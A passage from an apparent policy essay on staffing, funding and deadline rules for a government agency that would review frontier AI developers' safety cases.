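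That figure is too low if the reviews have to be quick. With a 30-day limit like the one Hassabis proposed, each case needs 16 people at once, so 32 reviewers can handle only two cases a month. If launches come at random, three or more will arrive in about a third of months. An agency with 64 reviewers could handle four cases at once and would fall behind in only about one month in 19. Competitors tend to launch at similar times, which makes the peaks higher. But reviewers who saw early drafts could spread the work out, and the cases for successive models would share much of their argument.

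At $500,000 each, 64 reviewers would cost $32 million a year, less than half of what METR recently raised in six months. Finding the reviewers would therefore be harder than funding them. Buhl and colleagues note that a regulator may have to pay more than usual public salaries, and many of the best candidates will have worked for the companies they would be judging. The agency would need rules on reviewers' shareholdings and on how soon they can take a job with a developer.

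A government could start by requiring all frontier developers to submit safety cases for information only. It would require permission only for models at the highest capability levels, where there are fewer cases to review and mistakes would do the most harm. Reviewers would judge the argument and the risk, and leave the company to judge the commercial benefits.

The law would also have to specify what happens if the agency misses its deadline. Automatic approval would reward developers for submitting long, confusing cases at busy times, while automatic refusal would give the agency little reason to hurry. A reasonable rule would let the agency extend the deadline once, provided it names the claims it still doubts and the evidence that would settle them.
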